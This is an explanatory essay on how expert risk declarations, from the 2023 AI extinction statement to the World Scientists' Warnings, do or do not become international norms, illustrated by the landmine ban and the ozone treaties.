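# How expert risk declarations do or do not become international norms and institutions

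## What counts as a declaration, a norm and an institution

An expert risk declaration is a public warning of a grave danger that people with recognised expertise sign as experts. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed one about nuclear weapons in 1955, some 1,700 scientists signed one about the global environment in 1992, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) signed one about their own field in 2023. Governments responded to some such warnings with treaties and inspectors, but did not act on others. Scholars of international relations study how a warning becomes a rule that states follow, and whether the experts contributed much to that change.

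The shortest of the three is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

The AI scientists who signed included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. A separate category of "other notable figures" listed Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, among others. According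 to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta signed.

The organisers had modest aims, which a declaration could achieve without any government action. Their preamble says that voicing concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI can be difficult, and that the statement aims to "open up discussion" and create "common knowledge" of how many experts share the concern. Common knowledge here means that worried experts know the others are worried, and each knows that the others know this too. The announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme.

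*Statement on AI Extinction* is a single sentence that specifies no addressee, forbidden act or deadline. Its brevity was useful because, as one commenter who was not among the organisers pointed out under the LessWrong copy, every further claim gives some desired signatory a reason to refuse. The signatories endorsed only that sentence. The call for action came in the press release, where Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said it was not too early to "set up institutions" and asked for the level of effort that the world had put into preventing nuclear war.

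### Norms, institutions and binding texts

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, give the usual definition of a norm: "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The actors here are mostly states. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, divides this definition into three parts: a moral "oughtness", a particular actor, and a particular act that others expect of that actor. The members of a society must share the expectation, and it must be specific enough for them to recognise a violator. If no actor is specified, Jurkovich calls it a moral principle, such as "elections ought to be regulated". This becomes a norm when the expectation is that good governments ought to regulate elections so that they are free and fair, because critics then know whom to shame.

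By this standard, the 2023 sentence expresses a moral principle rather than a norm. The word "should" supplies the oughtness, but "global priority" doesn't specify whose priority it is or what would count as neglecting it, so no government could be shown to have violated it. Jurkovich reaches the same conclusion about sustainable development, which states everywhere endorse but which has disappointed scholars who expected it to change conduct as norms do. Deciding who owes what is a large part of building a norm, and a declaration can attract many signatures by leaving that undecided.

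There is less agreement on how to recognise a norm once it exists. Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications that states feel obliged to offer. They cite the United States explaining why it still needed landmines in Korea, which it would have had no need to do without an emerging norm against the mines. Jurkovich thinks justification alone is poor evidence, since governments also call an act "the right thing to do" when nobody would have blamed them for not doing it. In April 2017, for instance, 41 donors pledged six billion dollars in aid for Syria, but a state that gave nothing would probably not have faced disapproval. Jurkovich's test is how others react to a violation. The Korean example arguably passes both tests, because a state that makes excuses expects disapproval.

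A publication by the Washington think tank Carnegie Endowment (2017) warns that policy discussions and media coverage often apply the word "norm" to other policy instruments. A treaty can also exist without the matching norm, at least among the public of a country that has joined it. The United States has ratified the UN Convention against Torture, yet Jurkovich cites a 2016 poll in which 63 percent of American respondents thought torture was often or sometimes justified and only 15 percent thought it never was.

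An institution is a lasting set of rules or a standing body, such as a treaty, an inspectorate or a scientific panel. Sociologists use the word more loosely, for any stable collection of practices and rules. Finnemore and Sikkink treat a norm as a single standard and an institution as a collection of norms. In their view, sovereignty is a set of norms that has changed over the centuries.

Some of these rules are legally binding. A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, and it binds a state once that state has consented, usually by ratifying it. A non-binding agreement may contain commitments that are just as detailed, but it creates no rights or obligations under international law. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on how to tell the two apart. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife,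 2026) reports the provisional view of the Commission's drafting committee that the test is whether the participants intended to be bound. A clause that disclaims legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not, though other provisions can contradict it. A document's title does not settle the question. Expert declarations are neither treaties nor non-binding agreements, because states did not make them, and they acquire legal weight only if governments later write a text of their own.

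### How far a warning can get

Five outcome levels describe how far a warning got.

| Outcome level | Example |
|---|---|
| Attention only | The World Scientists' Warning to Humanity (1992 and 2017) |
| Official agenda | Autonomous weapons in 2013, when states agreed to discuss them at the UN in Geneva |
| Advisory body or non-binding text | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988 |
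| Binding treaty | The Biological Weapons Convention (1972), a ban without inspectors |
| Binding treaty with checks on compliance | The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), a ban with inspectors |

The levels rank a warning's legal form, not its success in reducing the danger, so a warning can climb most of them while the danger gets worse. States adopted framework treaties on climate and on biodiversity in 1992. Yet according to *Actions speak louder than words*, a 2024 article that urges scientists to turn to activism, about 60 percent of all greenhouse gas emissions have been produced since the IPCC's first report.

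### The World Scientists' Warnings

The 1992 Warning reached only the lowest level, attention, although it had about as much scientific prestige behind it as a declaration can have. Henry Kendall, a Nobel laureate in physics and former chair of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, led the effort and wrote the text. *1992 World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Kendall, 1992) declared that human beings and the natural world were "on a collision course" and that "one or a few decades" remained to avert the threats. Early printings gave 1,575 signatories. The Union of Concerned Scientists (1994) later counted more than 1,600 from 70 countries, including 104 Nobel laureates, and its website now gives a total of about 1,700.

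Unlike the AI statement, the Warning had a loose deadline and a long list of demands. It called for action in five areas at once, from fossil fuels and deforestation to poverty, population and the equality of the sexes. It addressed "all humanity" and asked for help from scientists, business, religious leaders and the peoples of the world. The organisers sent it to government leaders, but it proposed no particular treaty that a foreign ministry could have accepted or rejected.

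*World scientists' warning to humanity*, Peace Magazine's reprint of the 1992 text with a short introduction, noted that the media had "virtually ignored" the document. The Union of Concerned Scientists tried again at the Kyoto climate summit with *World Scientists' Call for Action* (1997), which more than 1,500 scientists from 63 countries signed. Cottey (2022), in *Climate and nature emergency*, a review of the genre, judges that the 1992 text was eventually "largely forgotten", partly because it was published as a leaflet, outside the scientific literature.

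The ecologist William Ripple came across the 1992 warning, saw that matters had become worse, and with seven co-authors published a second one in *BioScience*, 25 years after the first. *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity: A Second Notice* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2017) had 15,364 signatories from 184 countries and plotted nine environmental indicators from 1960 onwards. Since 1992, annual carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 62 percent and the number of oxygen-starved "dead zones" in coastal waters by 75 percent, while the index of vertebrate abundance had fallen by 29 percent. Only the ozone indicator had clearly improved. Ripple and his co-authors concluded that humanity had in most respects not heeded the first warning.

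This time the press took notice. The University of Sydney's *Scientists' warning to humanity 'most talked-about paper'* (2018), a news item from the employer of one co-author, ranked the article sixth among more than nine million research outputs in online attention, as measured by the company Altmetric. *Le Monde* put it on the front page, and it prompted speeches in the Israeli Knesset and the legislature of British Columbia. It gathered about 20,000 endorsements within four months. The university's item mentions no law, treaty or official body that resulted. More warnings followed. The Alliance of World Scientists, which grew out of the article, invited signatures for a further article on the climate emergency, and other researchers published warnings about insects, large lakes, invasive species and many other subjects.

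Cottey reports critics' objections to the scientists' warnings, including that humanity is not a unified actor and that a flood of abstract information numbs readers. One letter to *BioScience* was titled "Warnings without power are futile". In *The role of scientists' warning in shifting policy from growth to conservation*, Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2018) agreed with its author that more scientists should hold policymaking posts. The Union of Concerned Scientists has since called parts of the 1992 letter "deeply problematic" because it centred on population and only briefly mentioned consumption in wealthy nations. Cottey defends the scientists because he thinks the warnings raised no false alarms and that it is unreasonable to hold scientists responsible for what politicians failed to do.

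### Telling whether a declaration caused anything

The simplest way to test whether a declaration could have caused a treaty or institution is to check which came first. Governments concluded the Montreal Protocol, which restricts ozone-depleting gases, in 1987, and emissions of those gases had peaked by the end of that decade. The Warning, which put ozone depletion first in its list of dangers, appeared in November 1992. Emissions fell by 68 percent after that year, but the treaty was already in place. The treaties on climate and biodiversity had opened for signature in June 1992, so the Warning cannot have caused any of the three. Even when a declaration did come first, the order alone is weak evidence that it had an effect. The first international summit on AI safety met in November 2023, after the one-sentence statement, but also after a year in which millions of people had started using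 ChatGPT.

Citations of the declaration by officials are better evidence, especially in records of how they reached a decision. The speeches in the Knesset and in British Columbia show that some legislators had read or heard of the Second Notice, but not that anybody voted differently. Politicians also cite experts to support decisions they have already made, so a minute written before a decision is stronger evidence than a speech given after it.

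Researchers can also trace wording. If a definition, threshold or unusual phrase appears in a declaration, then in a negotiating draft and finally in an adopted text, the experts probably contributed something, unless they and the negotiators both took it from an older source. This method is less useful for declarations with little content. An official document could borrow little from the AI statement except the word "extinction" and the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

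The hardest question is what would have happened without the declaration. Cottey offers a rough answer for the 1992 Warning by comparing the trends before and after it. In nearly all of the nine graphs, the decline continued at about the same pace. This comparison assumes that the earlier trends would have continued without the Warning, but things might have got worse faster. The Warning could also have led to a new law or agency long before any change showed in the carbon dioxide curve. Finnemore and Sikkink recommend a more demanding procedure, which they find in David Lumsdaine's work on foreign aid. Researchers work out what each rival explanation predicts, then gather the evidence that would separate them. For a declaration, the rival explanations are usually commercial interest, public fear, pressure from an ally, and a decision that officials had already made.

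Remembering only the warnings that worked makes experts look more powerful than they are. Anyone who starts from a list of famous treaties will find a worried scientist behind almost every one, because worried scientists are common. The failures are forgotten, as the 1992 Warning was until Ripple came across it. Jurkovich notes in a footnote that many, perhaps most, attempts to create norms fail. An accurate success rate would have to include the warnings about large lakes and cave ecosystems as well as those about ozone.

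The other error is to credit experts with what a disaster or a great power brought about. "Pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", Hendrycks said in the 2023 press release, although epidemiologists had been warning of one for decades. States adopted a pandemic agreement at the World Health Organization in 2025, after COVID-19 had killed millions, and a history that credited the agreement to the early warnings would leave out its main cause, the pandemic itself. In the case of biological weapons, a great power acted first. The United States renounced its own in 1969, three years before the treaty banning them, so anyone who credits the scientists has to show that they influenced President Nixon. Sometimes both deserve credit, as when a catastrophe makes governments want a rule and the experts who had been studying the problem determine what it contains.

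## How a norm spreads from a few states to many: the landmine ban

Anti-personnel landmines are small charges, usually buried, that explode when a person steps on them. As late as 1994, governments agreed that they were lawful weapons (Rutherford 2000, *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*). By the end of 1997, more than 120 governments had signed a treaty that forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer them. In an article the following year, Finnemore and Sikkink used the ban, alongside votes for women and the early laws of war, to illustrate a general account of how norms spread. They call it the norm life cycle and divide it into emergence, cascade and internalization.

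### The norm life cycle

Norms emerge because people or organisations, called norm entrepreneurs, work to persuade others to adopt them. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who came upon the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and bring about the first Geneva Convention, which protected wounded soldiers and those who cared for them. People like Dunant often gain nothing for themselves, and Finnemore and Sikkink think it is very hard to explain their actions without empathy, altruism or belief in an idea.

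Norm entrepreneurs work by persuasion, and they must always displace an older norm. Before 1864, commanders treated captured medical staff as spoils of war, so the Red Cross had to convince them that they could spare doctors and still win. Much of this work is what scholars call framing, or finding words that make a familiar practice look wrong. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some build their own, while others use a standing body such as the World Bank, whose staff influence which norms it promotes. Economists at the Bank resisted norms about basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the benefits.

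Supporters of a norm have usually written it into international rules before it spread widely, although women's suffrage spread without this step. A written rule specifies what counts as a violation, which Jurkovich's definition also requires, and gives states a procedure for responding to one.

Once enough states have adopted a norm, others begin to follow without pressure from their own citizens. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a norm cascade and attribute it to socialization, in which early adopters teach other states how a respectable state behaves. Diplomats praise and censure, sometimes backed by aid or sanctions, while campaigners and international organisations publicise which states have fallen short. Governments conform partly to protect their legitimacy, since a state with a bad reputation loses trust abroad and its own citizens judge it by what foreigners say about it. Governments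 also conform to show that they belong, and their leaders want both self-esteem and the esteem of others.

The evidence for conformity and esteem comes from psychological experiments on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that it is hard to generalise from these to states. They reply that campaigners often single out individual leaders, who can feel embarrassment even if a state cannot.

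At the end of a cascade, people stop arguing about the norm. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote, for example. Professional training helps because soldiers, doctors, lawyers and economists learn values along with techniques and take them into the ministries that hire them. Habit also helps, as officials who work together repeatedly come to trust one another and to follow the rule without considering the alternative. Internalized norms are powerful because people no longer question them, but this also makes them hard to study, since there is no debate to record.

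Women's suffrage provides the clearest figures on how a norm spreads. After the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, the first women's rights convention in the United States, it took more than eighty years for twenty countries to adopt women's suffrage, all under strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations. About 48 more adopted it in the twenty years after 1930, including some without such pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted it first, ahead of the great powers. The United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later.

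### When a norm tips

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that a norm rarely reaches the tipping point between emergence and cascade before a third of all states have adopted it. The roughly 60 states that supported a landmine ban in May 1997 were about a third of the total. In 1930, a third was about twenty states.

The other hypothesis is that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. By this definition, Britain and France could be critical to a landmine ban because they produced mines, but a country that neither made nor used them could not. Finnemore and Sikkink add that a state may also be critical because of its moral stature. They give the example of South Africa under Nelson Mandela, since its support for the ban influenced other African governments in particular. They argue that a cascade needs some of the critical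 states, but not all.

Neither hypothesis explains why a tipping point would exist. Twenty years earlier, the sociologist Mark Granovetter had proposed a mechanism for crowds and other groups whose members watch one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), a person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

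Suppose ten states have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 adopts the norm unprompted. That one adopter is enough for the state with threshold 1, and those two are enough for the state with threshold 2. The process continues until all ten have adopted.

If the state with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and the other nine states were unchanged, the first state would still adopt, but none would follow because every other state needs at least two adopters. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6.

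Let F(n) be the number of states whose threshold is n or lower. If n states have adopted the norm, F(n) will have adopted it after the next round, and adoption stops when F(n) = n. In the original group, F(n) is n + 1 until all ten states have joined. In the altered group, F(1) = 1, so adoption stops at one state.

A norm that spread worldwide and one that never gained a second adopter could therefore have had almost the same support. Researchers who looked only at average attitudes would see almost no difference between the two groups. In the altered group, a norm entrepreneur could change the outcome by persuading one of the two states with threshold 2 to adopt early. That state would become the second adopter, and the remaining eight would then follow in turn. But nobody can observe thresholds in advance, and governments have reasons to misstate theirs.

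*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports tipping points in an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and placed in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired group members at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Players saw only their own pair's choices and did not know their group's size, yet every group soon settled on one name.

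The experimenters then added confederates who used the same new name every time, whatever the consequences for themselves. In five groups, these committed minorities made up less than 25 percent of the population, and all five failed, with an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary players using the new name at the end. The largest minority to fail was 21 percent of its group. In the other five groups, the minority made up between 25 and 31 percent, and most of the ordinary players switched each time. In one pair of groups, adding a single confederate turned failure into success.

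Earlier estimates of the critical mass had ranged from 10 percent, in simulations of language, to as much as 40 percent, in studies of women in organisations. Centola and colleagues explained their own figure with a model in which each player picks the name that would have worked best in recent encounters. The longer the players' memories, the larger the minority has to be to change the convention. The players seemed to remember about twelve encounters, for which the model predicts a tipping point of roughly a quarter. The researchers do not expect 25 percent to hold for social conventions in general.

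The experiment's threshold of a quarter is not evidence for Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third. The quarter were activists planted in the experiment who never gave way, while the third are governments that have already adopted the norm. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another except that others used it, whereas a general who wants mines along a frontier has a reason to keep them whatever other countries do. Governments also know exactly who has joined and how powerful they are, which the players did not. The experiment does show that a convention that looks completely stable can collapse after a very small increase in the number of people opposing it.

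### Which norms travel

The content of a norm also affects its chances of spreading. Finnemore and Sikkink cite other scholars' suggestions that clear, specific norms do better than vague ones, and that norms claiming to hold for everybody spread further than those tied to a local way of life. Sikkink and Margaret Keck argued that norms do especially well across cultures if they demand equal legal opportunity or protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, particularly when the causal chain between the act and the injury is short.

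This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes succeeded while the temperance movement, which many of the same people organised, never reached a tipping point. Drinking seems to harm mainly the drinker. Norms against smoking became stronger once the public learned that second-hand smoke harms bystanders.

New norms also gain support when they fit with older ones, although campaigners often have to construct the connection. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", because the name likened it to male circumcision, which many societies accept.

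Richard Price, who has studied the bans on both chemical weapons and landmines, disputes that a norm's content decides whether it spreads. He points out that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many weapons that armies use freely. Still, a short causal chain between an action and its harm is a useful test for expert warnings. A surgeon treating a landmine victim can explain the cause of the injury easily, while the 1992 World Scientists' Warning described harms that millions of people cause, through the atmosphere or an ecosystem, to victims who may not yet be born.

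### From the operating table to Ottawa

Armies traditionally laid mines to protect positions or steer an enemy into their line of fire, and most of the casualties were soldiers. From the Vietnam War onwards, Rutherford writes, poorly trained forces used mines more widely, and in the long civil wars that followed they often laid them where civilians lived. No one had counted the mines in the ground. The US State Department estimated in 1998 that there were between 59 and 69 million, while the United Nations had earlier given a figure of 110 million. Rutherford writes that mines killed more than 24,000 people a year, most of them civilians.

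The Red Cross had argued since the 1970s that such weapons broke two old rules of war, which require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbid them to cause unnecessary suffering. Governments responded with a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms, but the protocol placed only minimal limits on mines. The media and most policymakers then lost interest for a decade.

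The people who revived the subject had seen the injuries firsthand. In 1991 the Red Cross surgeons Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver described the pattern of wounds in 757 mine casualties, and the burden on hospitals, in the *British Medical Journal*. The same year two American human rights groups, Physicians for Human Rights and Asia Watch, published *The Coward's War*, a report on Cambodia that called for a ban on landmines. They estimated that one person in 236 there was an amputee. One of the investigators was Rae McGrath, a former British soldier who had founded a mine clearance charity, the Mines Advisory Group.

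In October 1992 six organisations, including McGrath's charity and Physicians for Human Rights, started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, with Jody Williams as its coordinator. By 1999 it had more than 1,400 member groups in about ninety countries. Rutherford argues that the campaign used alarming statistics and victims' stories to draw the attention of governments and the public to mines, and that it led people to see mines as a question of humanitarian law rather than military policy. The timing was also lucky. A Canadian diplomat told a forum in 1997 that there had been nothing else on the arms control agenda to distract negotiators. Rutherford had a personal stake in the ban, having lost both legs to a mine in Somalia in 1993 and then campaigned for it himself.

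Medical evidence showed that mines did terrible harm, but defence ministries replied that their forces needed the weapons. The Red Cross responded in 1996 with *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study by retired British brigadier Patrick Blagden. He examined 26 conflicts and found none in which mines had played a major part in the outcome. Serving and retired officers from 19 countries endorsed his conclusions. In April of that year, fifteen retired American commanders published an open letter to President Clinton in the *New York Times*. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and they called a ban humane and militarily responsible.

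The generals' letter is the closest thing in this history to an expert risk declaration. It was more specific than many such declarations, because the signatories addressed Clinton and requested a particular action. They were also experts on the point in dispute. Clinton still did not sign the treaty. The letter and the Red Cross study were probably more useful to governments already inclined to join, since a defence minister could cite them when his own generals objected.

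Official talks had meanwhile stalled. At France's request, a conference to review the 1980 convention met in Vienna in autumn 1995 and in Geneva the following year. Delegates decided by consensus, so any government could block a ban, as later happened in the talks on autonomous weapons. In May 1996 they agreed only on tighter restrictions, such as requiring mines to be detectable with metal detectors, and gave governments up to nine years to comply with some of these rules.

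Some governments had already acted on their own. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995. In October 1996 Canada hosted about fifty sympathetic governments in Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. Austria wrote a first draft. Governments had to accept the aim of a total ban to take full part in the negotiations, and two-thirds of the delegations could carry a vote at the final conference, so opponents could not block the treaty. The United States preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, another body that works by consensus, but the talks there made no progress.

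About 60 states supported the ban by May 1997. Britain, which had favoured the Geneva route, changed course that month after Labour won the general election, and France joined in June under a new government. A conference in Brussels at the end of June brought the number of declared supporters to 97. Diana, Princess of Wales, had drawn television crews to Angola's minefields in January. Her death on 31 August, the day before the final negotiations opened in Oslo, put landmines back in the news.

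In Oslo the American delegation asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before the main obligations took effect. The other delegations refused, the United States withdrew, and the conference adopted the text on 18 September. The campaign and Jody Williams received the Nobel Peace Prize in October.

### Signatures and ratifications

The official United Nations record, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, lists 121 states that signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. Kenya signed on 5 December and Zambia on 12 December, bringing the year's total to 123. Only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified the treaty that month. Finnemore and Sikkink's statement that "124 states ratified" it in December 1997 conflicts with this record.

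Other sources give slightly different totals. *Joining the Mine Ban Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), counts 122 signatures in Ottawa, while Rutherford counts Belgium and 122 others. A discrepancy of one or two is trivial, but the difference between signing and ratifying matters. A state that has only signed a treaty agrees not to defeat its purpose, but is not yet bound by its obligations. The states that signed so quickly in December 1997 were promising to join.

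The treaty needed forty ratifications to enter into force, and it reached that number on 16 September 1998, when Burkina Faso and Equatorial Guinea deposited theirs. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, and Rutherford reports that no major international agreement had done so faster. The campaign had reached the binding-treaty level on the outcome scale within seven years of its founding. The treaty requires members to report on their stockpiles and allows them to request a fact-finding mission, but it has no standing inspectorate.

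The idea of a tipping point is hard to apply to the landmine ban because two measures of it give different dates. In a footnote, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a treaty's entry into force may serve as a rough sign that a norm has reached critical mass. This would put the tipping point in 1998 or 1999, a year or more after the cascade it should have started. Their other measure, a third of all states, counts declarations of support and gives May 1997. Anyone looking for tipping points in other cases has to decide beforehand what to count.

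### How well the model fits

Much of the landmine ban's history matches the norm life cycle. Norm entrepreneurs with first-hand knowledge built an organisation, gave an accepted weapon a new meaning and won over a group of mostly middle-sized states, after which support doubled in about seven months. But Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when one will. Their threshold of one third of states describes past cases, so a campaigner with the support of 50 states could not use it to tell whether ten more would be enough.

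The 121 signatures in two days are weak evidence that states were imitating one another, because Axworthy had set the signing date fourteen months ahead and governments that meant to join had good reason to do so at the ceremony, in front of the cameras. The rise from about 60 declared supporters in May to 97 in June is better evidence, because governments committed one after another and could see who had already done so. But Britain, one of the two critical states that changed sides in this period, did so after an election in which the winning party had promised to ban the trade in mines, whereas according to the model, domestic pressure matters less once the tipping point has passed.

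Finnemore and Sikkink also drew their stages mainly from norms that succeeded, which raises the same problem as histories that cover only successful warnings. Apart from temperance, they examine hardly any failures, so they cannot show that failed campaigns lacked devoted entrepreneurs, good organisations or vivid images of suffering.

Realists, who explain what states do by power and security, argue instead that governments gave up a weapon they hardly needed, and that those that did need it stayed out. The membership fits this fairly well. Landmine Monitor's *Status of the Convention* (2014), a list kept by the campaign's own researchers, had 162 parties in November 2014. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United States, Israel and both Koreas were not among them. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined only in 2012. Greece and Turkey, two neighbours with a history of conflict,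 deposited the documents to join on the same day in September 2003, which suggests that neither wanted to disarm before the other. Five members that border Russia gave notice of withdrawal in 2025.

Rutherford accepts that realism can explain who signed, but objects that it cannot explain why governments were discussing a ban in the first place, since the military value of mines had not suddenly fallen in 1992. This seems right, and the two accounts are compatible. Campaigners and experts got governments to consider a ban, and each government's security situation then did much to determine whether it signed. Belgium, for example, could accept the surgeons' arguments at much less risk to its security than South Korea could.

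### Can a norm work without the great powers?

The largest military powers did not join the landmine ban, which is a problem for the hypothesis about critical states. If a critical state is one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, then Russia, China and the United States were surely critical, because they held some of the world's largest stocks of mines. Finnemore and Sikkink reply that a cascade needs only some critical states, and they point to Britain and France. But this definition is so flexible, especially since states can also qualify through moral stature, that an observer can nearly always find a critical state that joined just before a norm succeeded.

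Adam Bower gives the fullest defence of treaties made without the great powers in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the mine ban and the International Criminal Court. He argues that a treaty can change what states in general regard as acceptable, including states that have refused to join. Middle powers and campaigners can write a clear legal rule on their own, and the rule then has the authority that governments already grant to international law. States outside the treaty can reject its obligations but have difficulty stopping others from judging them by it.

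American policy after 1997 is good evidence for this view. The United States did not join the treaty, yet for many years it produced no new anti-personnel mines, exported none and hardly used any. Successive administrations explained their policy by reference to the treaty. China stopped exporting mines and has voted for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. However, some of this restraint began before the treaty. Congress had suspended American exports in 1992, so the treaty cannot have been the original reason for stopping them.

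States that believed they were in danger still used mines. Russian forces used them in Chechnya in the 1990s, and India and Pakistan laid large numbers along their border in the crisis of 2001 and 2002, despite the stigma. The treaty had been in force for almost three years by then, but neither country had joined it.

How far Bower's argument extends to other dangers depends on how they cause harm. A mine kills people near where it was laid, so each government that gives up mines makes some fields safer, whatever other governments do. A ban that covers three-quarters of the world's states can therefore prevent a large share of the injuries. Wide membership would offer much less protection against a danger that one state outside the agreement could impose on everybody.

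## How scientific claims gain authority with governments: the ozone treaties

The chemists who warned about the ozone layer in 1974 had only a theory about what an apparently harmless gas would do many miles above the ground. Nobody had measured any damage, and the chemists had no injuries to point to, unlike the surgeons who wanted a ban on landmines and had treated the victims themselves. Thirteen years later, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their production of the chemicals implicated by the theory. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), a paper from an environmental policy institute in Washington, credits policymakers who "listened to science". That does not explain why they listened in this case, since governments hear from scientists on many subjects and often do nothing.

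### Epistemic communities

The best-known answer comes from the American political scientist Peter Haas. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expert influence, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a finding is valid, and a policy aim they expect to improve human welfare.

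A group needs all four to qualify as an epistemic community. Economists share methods but not political values, so they are a profession, while Keynesian economists might be an epistemic community. Lobby groups share values and aims, but Haas expects them to keep lobbying when evidence undermines their position, whereas members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate. The 1,700 signatories of the 1992 World Scientists' Warning would probably not qualify, since they came from many disciplines and had no single policy in common.

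Haas doubts that governments know what they want on technical subjects, though most theories of international relations assume they do. A minister who has never heard of stratospheric chemistry can't tell whether a ban on a refrigerant would help or hurt the country, or which allies and voters would support it. Officials often don't realise how little they understand until a crisis forces them to ask for help. Sometimes the experts themselves cause the crisis, when newspapers report a finding.

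Once officials ask for advice, experts can explain causes, predict the results of each option and point out who would gain or lose. A government may then discover an interest it didn't know it had. Experts also help draft policies, and influence the choice by ruling out some options before ministers see them. Their influence lasts longest if they take posts in ministries and international secretariats. Haas accepts that politicians often consult experts only to justify a decision or to have someone to blame, but he thinks the experts can still steer policy in a direction the politicians had not planned.

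He does not claim that experts are always right or that they can overrule powerful states. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who planned the international economy after the Second World War and found that their agreement mattered only on issues outside the main political fights.

Later researchers asked why governments use some expert assessments and ignore others. Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and their co-editors, in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), found that an assessment influences people who consider it relevant to a decision they face, scientifically credible, and fairly made, with their own concerns and experts included. Each audience judges this separately, so a report by American scientists might satisfy American officials on all three counts but still seem to an Indian official to reflect American concerns.

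### The chlorine theory and the spray-can bans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and from the 1930s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and many other products. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. He assumed they were harmless. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying rocket exhaust at the University of Michigan, suggested that chlorine could destroy ozone in the stratosphere for decades, but nobody knew of a large source of chlorine at that height.

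Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California at Irvine identified one in *Nature* in June 1974. CFCs do not break down or wash out in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), and a second reaction sets the chlorine free again:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

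ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA. With less ozone, people would get more skin cancer, and crops and marine life would suffer.

Rowland took the theory to Congress, the press and any town willing to hear him. Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes* quotes an interview in which Lovelock, an early opponent of regulation, said that Rowland had "barnstormed". Lovelock disliked this way of doing science but thought that neither the public nor politicians would have taken the problem seriously without it.

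The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, replied on 30 June 1975 with a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. The company promised to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Meanwhile, DuPont and other producers paid for research and asked officials to wait two or three years for the results.

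Consumers acted before the federal government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would give up CFC propellants, and other large brands followed (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). Oregon banned them. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let regulators act on a reasonable expectation of harm, without conclusive proof. Federal agencies banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in March 1978, with exceptions for essential uses (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*, 1993). Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps.

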